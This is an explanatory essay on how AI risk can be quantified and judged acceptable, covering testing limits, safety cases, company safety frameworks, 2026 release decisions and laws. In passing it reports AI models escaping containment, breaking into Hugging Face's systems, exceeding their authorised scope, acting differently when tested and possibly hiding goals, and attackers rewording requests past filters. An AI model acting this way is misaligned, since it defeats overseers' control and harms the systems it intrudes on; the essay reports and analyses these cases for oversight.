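Testing alone cannot establish failure rates as low as aviation's one in a billion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the example of a computer allowed to fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. A computer that just met this standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before failing. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

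Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the same standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that receive few inputs and are quick to test are an exception. A program that handled one input a day, but took a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need about 16 months of testing. Many AI filters are also quick to test, but somebody has to judge whether each answer was correct, and for questions about weapons that may require a scarce specialist.

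Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also consider other evidence, such as good engineering practice and back-up systems. Combining all the evidence supports stronger claims, but these often still fall short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny ever setting a fixed limit on what people can prove. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt may now be whether the test set-up is trustworthy.

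Analysing a program's code can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate how often it fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random testing with automated reasoning about the code, which helps most when failures are rare but concentrated among particular inputs. Trained AI models are much harder to analyse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that methods for quantifying safety are not yet common or practical for frontier AI.

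### Attackers choose the inputs

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent. An attacker breaks both assumptions. A filter that fails on one request in a million has a 97% chance of passing 30,000 randomly chosen tests, and testers would then correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. But an attacker will keep rewording a request until one version gets through, then reuse that version and perhaps publish it, so that the filter fails almost every time for anyone who copies the wording.

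Such failures are easy to find if enough people look for them. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying, before deployment, that an AI system's chance of failure is below a stated limit. The certificate would apply only to a defined range of inputs, and the system would need a separate detector for inputs outside it. This might work well for a parcel-sorting machine, but it is much less reassuring for a chatbot, because an attacker can submit inputs outside the range or search for the rare failures within it.

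Testers can partly avoid the problem by counting attackers instead of requests. If 30 skilled teams each spend a month attacking a safeguard and all of them fail, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar teams would succeed. If only three teams try and all fail, the upper bound is 63%. Even 30 failures would be weak evidence about attackers with more money, or about a technique invented a month later.

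### Inconclusive tests

Some tests of AI have become too easy to measure the best models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". In June, METR said its figures for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were not robust.

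When a model completes nearly every task in a test, testers learn little about how much harder a task it could manage. If a developer has set a capability threshold at 40 hours, a result of "at least 16 hours" doesn't show whether the model has crossed it. To show that it hasn't, the developer needs an upper limit on the model's ability. Models may also behave differently when they can tell a test from real use.

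Trials with people can also be inconclusive because few participants complete the tasks. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those who could use AI models and 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and if the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four people and five people.

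So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting even a large relative effect, so it does not show that the models gave no dangerous help. By a standard calculation, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the separate tasks to estimate how much AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the chance by about a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as high.

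Whether this counts as a pass depends on the criterion. The trial is good evidence that the models did not raise the completion rate by 25 percentage points, because even the highest plausible increase is below 10 points. It cannot show that AI raised a novice's chance at a typical task by less than half, because much of the interval lies above 1.5. A developer should therefore claim a pass only if the whole interval falls below the largest tolerable increase. The trial is also weak evidence about today's models, because it used models from mid-2025.

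### Estimates from experts

Where tests and historical records are lacking, assessors ask experts. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both a field such as biosecurity and how AI is developing, and that even these people struggle to give informed estimates without data. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware study, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. Groups of human experts also disagree with one another, so the human estimate is not a reliable standard for judging the simulated one.

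Multiplying several estimates makes the uncertainty worse. Suppose a risk model multiplies four numbers, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about four. If all four err in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 16. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling these connections properly takes a lot of work because five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

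Nobody can check estimates of the total risk against experience. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that assessors want to predict have not happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of predicting them. Risk models also cover only the scenarios that their makers chose. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many models give lower bounds on the risk, which makes them poorly suited to showing that a system is safe.

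Developers can still make some decisions with rough estimates. Two risk models might give estimates of the annual damage from ransomware that differ tenfold, yet both show that closing suspicious accounts faster would prevent more of it than improving the filter. That is enough for a developer to decide what to improve next, but not whether the damage is below a limit.

### Wider safety margins

According to Littlewood and Strigini, people who cannot prove that a system meets its requirement can use it with limited confidence, decide not to use it, or openly set a less strict requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regard setting a less strict requirement as a social and political choice about acceptable risk, and object to stretching the technical evidence to avoid that choice.

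A developer with limited confidence in its risk estimate can still use a system if it adds a safety margin, as in the ransomware example. An EU code of practice calls for a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. A developer who thinks its estimate may be ten times too low should aim for an estimated risk of a tenth of the limit. Proving a failure rate ten times lower by testing takes ten times as many trials without a failure.

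A margin can also make a threshold testable. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, its developer could require stronger safeguards at 10 hours, a level METR's tasks can still measure. However, this would also restrict some harmless models.

A safety margin protects against errors in a known quantity, but it may do nothing about a hazard nobody has considered. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer give the example of old bridges and pressure vessels. Engineers who could not calculate loads accurately added extra supports and thicker walls, but these structures could still fail in unexpected ways, when metal turned brittle or wind set a bridge vibrating.

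### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and update it until they take the system out of service.

For the vulnerability-finding model, the main claim might be that offering it to vetted hospitals keeps the added risk of a shutdown within the limit. The developer would have to support this with narrower claims, each with its own evidence: that vetting keeps criminals out, that the filter stops most of those who get past it, and that thieves cannot copy the weights. A critic who thinks the vetting is weak can then challenge that claim directly and see what depends on it.

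Even a good argument supports only so much confidence. If a safety case depends on five independent claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be about 77% sure of all five. There is also a chance that the argument contains a mistake nobody has spotted:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if flawed)

Suppose the risk of disaster is one in a million if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it is flawed, and there is a 1% chance that it is flawed. The total risk is then about 11 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw, so reducing the one-in-a-million figure would barely lower the total.

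Some researchers want developers to argue in a safety case that the chance of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as a system is deployed. Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers designed the method for mature technical systems, and a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, so it may give people a false sense of safety. Jackson and colleagues think safety cases complement risk models, which can supply the estimates the argument needs.

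A safety case still seems worth requiring, because reviewers can find an unsupported assumption more easily in a written argument than in test results. The main danger is that developers write it to justify a release they already want. An outside reviewer should therefore look for flaws, and should not lose business for finding them.

### Staged release with monitoring

A developer can also offer a system to a few users, watch what happens and widen access if nothing goes wrong. For harm that grows with use,

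expected harm = number of uses × chance of failure per use × harm per failure

so a release to a hundredth of the eventual users can have a failure rate 100 times higher for the same expected harm. This gives some support to Littlewood and Strigini's suggestion that certain systems could face less strict requirements early in their working lives.

A successful first stage is only limited evidence that a wider release would be safe. If 100 clinics use the vulnerability-finding model for three months without an incident, the developer has 25 clinic-years of experience. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as 12% a year for each clinic. At that rate, 5,000 clinics would have 600 incidents a year. The developer would do better to expand in steps, so that each stage provides enough evidence for the next.

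Staged release also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Ziosi and colleagues say that current information about how people use frontier models, and what harm results, is limited and mostly shared voluntarily. A developer's own staff are often the first to use a new model, and outsiders know very little about how companies decide to allow that.

The approach works best for harm that people can see and repair. It is a poor way to learn about a pandemic or an AI system that escapes control, since the first failure could be the disaster itself. Releasing a model's weights to a small group is not a safe first stage either, because any member could copy them and pass them on.

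### The burden of proof

Much of the evidence will be inconclusive, so somebody has to decide in advance what to do in that case. One possible default is to release a system unless a test shows that it is dangerous. Under that rule, developers could release the models tested in Hong and colleagues' trial. The opposite default is to withhold a system until its developer shows that it is safe enough. If "safe enough" means that AI raises a novice's chance of success at a typical task by no more than half, developers could not release those models on the basis of the trial.

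The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for danger. If critics must prove harm, a developer gains from running a small trial, because small trials seldom find statistically significant differences. If the developer must prove safety, a small trial fails because its confidence interval is too wide, so the developer has a reason to pay for a larger one. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on developers, who also know their systems best.

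The main objection to requiring proof of safety before release is that withholding a useful system also does harm. If hospitals wait a year for a model that finds security vulnerabilities, they remain exposed to flaws it would have found. No number of trials can prove that a risk is zero, so a demand for proof also means little without a standard for how much risk is acceptable.

It therefore makes sense to vary the burden with the stakes. Suppose that ten people would die if the release were delayed by a year. If the worst plausible accident would kill 100 people, releasing the system now saves lives on average as long as the chance of that accident is below 1 in 10. If the accident would kill 10,000, the chance must be below 1 in 1,000. A developer who can show only that the chance is below 1 in 100 should release the system in the first case and wait in the second. The case for waiting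 is stronger still when the harm would be permanent, because the developer can still release the system later.

### Do thresholds assume knowledge that nobody has?

Collman and colleagues object to how frontier developers use thresholds in general. Their essay is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, but it represents their own views. They examined five companies' safety policies, dating from December 2023 to March 2025, and several of the companies have since revised them.

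According to Collman and colleagues, capability thresholds can keep people safe only if the developer has listed every important route to catastrophe, the tests detect every dangerous ability, and the safeguards then work. Developers do not know whether any of these conditions holds.

The argument is most persuasive about the list of capability thresholds. Collman and colleagues point out that a model might help somebody engineer a pathogen through deep practical knowledge of biology, an exceptional ability to learn new skills, or an exceptional ability to plan and delegate. A threshold for biological knowledge would miss the other two. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may have crossed an unlisted one as well. They argue that covering 99% of the possible routes can mean stopping only 1% of attacks when an opponent searches for gaps.

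To remedy this, they want each developer to publish numerical estimates of the total risk and the reliability of its safeguards, along with the residual risk it would accept. They would include a figure for unanticipated dangers, even if it is a guess, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different implications from 2% or 0.2%. They expect honest figures would be too high to justify continuing development.

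The usual reply is that people will make these decisions anyway. A company that sets no criterion still has to release its model or hold it back, and its managers rely on a standard that nobody else can see. If the threshold is written down, outsiders can check whether the company followed it and can criticise the threshold itself. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that risk modelling does not have to predict the future perfectly, as long as it helps people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty.

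This is a good reason to write the criterion down, but not to approve a release, because holding a model back is also a decision. It is also much easier to check that a company obeyed its threshold than that the threshold keeps harm within the limit.

Collman and colleagues' remedy has a similar weakness. Suppose a company limits the total risk to 1% and guesses that unanticipated dangers add 5%. No safeguard against the known dangers could then bring the total within the limit, so the guess alone would rule out releasing the model. But a different assessor might guess 0.2%, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show who is closer. Publishing the guesses would usefully reveal why the two assessors disagree about release, but a regulator still would not know which of them to believe.

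Both arguments support an explicit criterion with three possible results: met, not met and not shown. For a model with a 40-hour threshold, METR's "at least 16 hours" would count as "not shown", so the company could no longer treat an uninformative test as a pass. The criterion should also specify what the company does after a "not shown" result. A limited release to vetted users might be reasonable if the worst outcome is a software failure that engineers can repair, but a model that might help cause a pandemic should stay unreleased until a better test exists.

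## What criteria do AI companies use, and how have they applied them?

Frontier AI developers publish safety policies that list dangerous capabilities and describe what the developer will do if a model has them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each revised their policies several times, but neither has published the maximum likelihood of catastrophe it would accept. Both rely mainly on capability thresholds written in words, so staff have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, and executives have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

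### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the older document as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as a public application of parts of it.

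The newer framework defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of losses, from a single incident. This is not a complete risk threshold because it gives a severity but no likelihood. HSE's limit on accidents of about that size includes both. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which it does not define.

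To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. If these don't rule the threshold out, staff consider further evidence, such as attempts by specialists to misuse the model, and make what the company calls a holistic judgement. OpenAI errs on the side of caution by treating test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show that they hadn't.

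At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, adds safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before outside release. But the advisory group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it will. Accounts also conflict about who does the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

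*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes the framework's sections on safeguards for not specifying a level of assurance, which means the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because a developer required to have "sufficient" safeguards can always conclude that it has them if nothing defines "sufficient". OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so it may yet fix this.

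### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists two sets of measures for each capability threshold. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its rivals do. The second set contains the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low, and it does not promise to adopt these alone.

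For automated AI research, what Anthropic recommends to all developers differs greatly from what it plans to do itself. It recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that neither the developer's own chief executive nor even attackers backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the findings. It could do all of this and still find that the risk was high.

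The table compares the two companies' main thresholds. OpenAI's entry for AI research comes from the 2025 framework and the rest from the 2026 one.

| Hazard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
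| Novel weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Replaces a world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cyberattack | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Doubles the pace of AI progress, or could replace all research staff at a competitive cost |
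| Loss of control | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring (provisional) | Has enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |

Some of these thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help that tools available in 2021 could give. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops small increases in risk from building up unnoticed, but to test against it, researchers have to keep volunteers from using tools they now use daily.

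At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Every three to six months, they approve a Risk Report that must describe this risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead depends largely on marginal risk, approval is also required from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees choose some of the directors. These rules make clear who accepts the risk, but all of those people belong to the company or its governing bodies.

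Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses its main conclusions about likelihood in words. For example, it calls severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment in a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, each calling such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on different evidence, such as experience with earlier models or the latest alignment tests. The four claims may not be independent, since a model that could hide its goals might mislead testers in more than one way at once. Readers also can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 5% or 0.1%.

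### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. For weapons and cyberattack, a model reaches the level if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Because expected harm includes likelihood, this definition is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but it doesn't include a number. A company governance body must find the safety case adequate before a model at that level goes on general release.

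Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" makes this a marginal test, since a model would not meet it if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If a model fell short of that test but still gave significant help, Meta would withhold it until safeguards reduced the risk. A leadership team made the decision.

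xAI came closest to explicit performance criteria. Its August 2025 framework set two numerical pass marks for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

Outsiders can check a result against xAI's thresholds, which they can't do with "acceptable levels", but the thresholds are lenient. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one answer is about 40%. A model that was dishonest in 49% of the MASK cases would also pass, which seems to offer little reassurance about loss of control. xAI did not derive either figure from a limit on harm.

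### How outsiders have graded the policies

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices. Almost none of the companies had defined a risk tolerance in numbers.

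The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company received higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is smarter than people.

Both assessments found the policies weak, but their findings depend on which criteria their authors chose, and a high score for a policy doesn't show that the company follows it. Both came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI published its second framework in May. The companies' decisions during 2026 are better evidence of how the criteria work.

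### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted defenders in April 2026 because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. No threshold in the company's policy required this, because the policy has none for cyberattacks. Earlier that month, Anthropic (2026) had clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it remained free to pause development in situations the policy does not cover. Executives therefore relied on their own judgement to decide which hazard to act on, assess the evidence and select partners.

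People disagree about what the delay of Mythos shows about Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that version 3 of its policy dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the delay among the company's costly decisions. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial cost when no rule requires it to. But it doesn't answer Calvin's objection, because the policy would have allowed Anthropic to release the model, and other executives might have done so.

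### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattack when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments.

The finding came shortly after another OpenAI model under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI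 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that nobody had been monitoring the model that broke out.

On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

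This is the clearest case of a published criterion influencing a decision. OpenAI had set the threshold more than a year earlier, acted on suspicion before it had proof, and announced both steps. Staff still had to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected those systems must be, but these questions made little difference once OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold.

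Much more depended on the safeguards. Under the threshold, OpenAI had to strengthen them, but not to any specified level. OpenAI had published no figure comparable to the 57% in the ransomware example, such as the share of attackers its filters had to stop or the hours of skilled work needed to get past them. An outsider can therefore confirm that the company followed its procedure, but not that the risk from the release stayed within any particular limit.

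### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

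The problem here was what the model tended to do, whereas the first Astra was designated for what it could do. OpenAI's published tiers for loss of control describe abilities, such as evading detection. A model that repeatedly exceeds its instructions but can't hide it might not reach the tier, yet it would still be unsafe to put in charge of a customer's computer. "Reliably" could mean almost any rate, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or when it would be ready. A useful criterion would be a maximum rate, such as one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks, with a stricter limit for irreversible actions.

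A security failure in the same month made caution easier to justify. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get around the barrier between it and the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November statement. OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, a standard that engineers can test repeatedly. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so the time it takes to notice a problem and give the order also needs a limit.

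### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for novel weapons.

The first threshold concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science education, so researchers can test it by recruiting such people for an uplift trial. The main judgement is how much help counts as "significant". Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic applies protections that include filters on dangerous questions and answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and defences against theft of the model's weights.

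The second threshold is much harder to test. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would have to do work that perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world can do, and the resulting weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as Covid-19. Researchers can't hire enough of those specialists for a large trial, and nobody should build the weapon to see whether the design works, so they have to infer whether a model meets the threshold from safer tasks and expert opinion. Anthropic had also revised this threshold in May, four months before the release, to better match the threat it was worried about.

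A mistake about the second threshold would have a limited effect on Anthropic's own plans. For novel weapons, the company plans protections at least as strong as those for known weapons, covering more topics. It would also prepare advice for governments on detecting such threats early. For the industry, Anthropic recommends much stricter protections, under which even well-resourced teams would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It expects that this would take security at about the fourth of five levels on a scale published by the research organisation RAND. The judgement that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold therefore mainly affected whether Anthropic had to admit to falling short of its own recommendation.

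Anthropic has set one clear test for its safeguards against these weapons. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that could find ways around its filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward schemes that ran from April to September. The goal had a pass mark, a deadline and a published result, which few other company commitments have. But it measures how well Anthropic finds weaknesses. The company would also need to know how many remain after it fixes those it found, and how much skilled work an attacker needs to find another.

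### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's most disputed threshold has been the one for AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if they cause a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at double the usual rate, that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

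Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years multiply together, so a year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If r is the speed-up,

gain in one year = 9ʳ

A speed-up of 1.5 gives a gain of 27, and a speed-up of 1.97 gives about 76.

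Those figures are close to the ones in dispute. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had access to an unredacted version, used the report's figures to calculate a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

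METR also spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Since the interval includes 2, the benchmark result alone doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Individual researchers interpret the full evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

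Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. Even if accurate, this estimate wouldn't show whether the model met Anthropic's threshold, which concerns AI progress rather than each researcher's output. Researchers who write code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a document for investors ahead of its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It explained that it had based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had reported that the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the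 later one concerns the company's direction.

One good reason to let forecasts count is that benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it has finished. Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic would not let it publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a regulator could examine the forecasts in confidence without creating the same danger.

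Anthropic also changed the definition of the threshold while its models were approaching it. In February 2026 it acknowledged that ruling out that a model had met an earlier version required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement.

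Anthropic published a coherent explanation for the change, as a developer should when it revises a criterion. But the change made the threshold harder to cross at a time when there was a real chance of crossing it. Only people inside the company know whether they would have made the same change if their models had been far below the threshold.

Anthropic's plan for the threshold calls for better security, monitoring and reporting, but meeting the threshold did not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to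 any incident. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The plan requires neither kind of delay, so executives again decided how cautious to be, and they can decide when to resume.

### A shared limit on capability

Within hours of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed limits for all developers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, states that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want common standards for how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed each limit. For the first limit, it would mainly have to prove that people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI left open who would enforce these requirements.

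OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but would also use other tests. Perplexity remains useful after the best models outgrow a benchmark, because a model can keep getting better at prediction long after it has solved every task in the benchmark. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

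Nobody has established how much harm a model with a given perplexity could do. Two models might predict text equally well even though only one has learned to attack computer networks. Regulators could use perplexity to choose which models to examine, much as they already use training compute, but they would still need to test for each hazard separately before deciding which models to allow.

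## What do laws and standards require?

AI laws and standards mostly require developers to manage risk without specifying how much risk is tolerable. Several define how severe a harm must be to count, but they seldom set a limit on how likely that harm may be. HSE's limit for industrial accidents covers both severity and likelihood, since it allows an accident that kills 50 or more people no more than once in 5,000 years. If a law sets no limit on likelihood, someone else has to set one, usually the company that wants to release the system.

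| Instrument | How severe a harm counts | Tolerable likelihood | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, with no minimum | Not stated | The provider of the system |
| EU Code of Practice | Four kinds of large-scale harm, described in words | Not stated | The provider, which must justify its criteria |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Not stated | The developer |
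| NIST framework (US) | Not stated | Not stated | The organisation using it |
| Seoul commitments | "Severe" risks | Not stated | Each company |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates many systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few uses and classes others, such as sorting job applications or keeping an electricity supply safe, as "high-risk". The provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks for as long as it exists. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must reduce these risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable".

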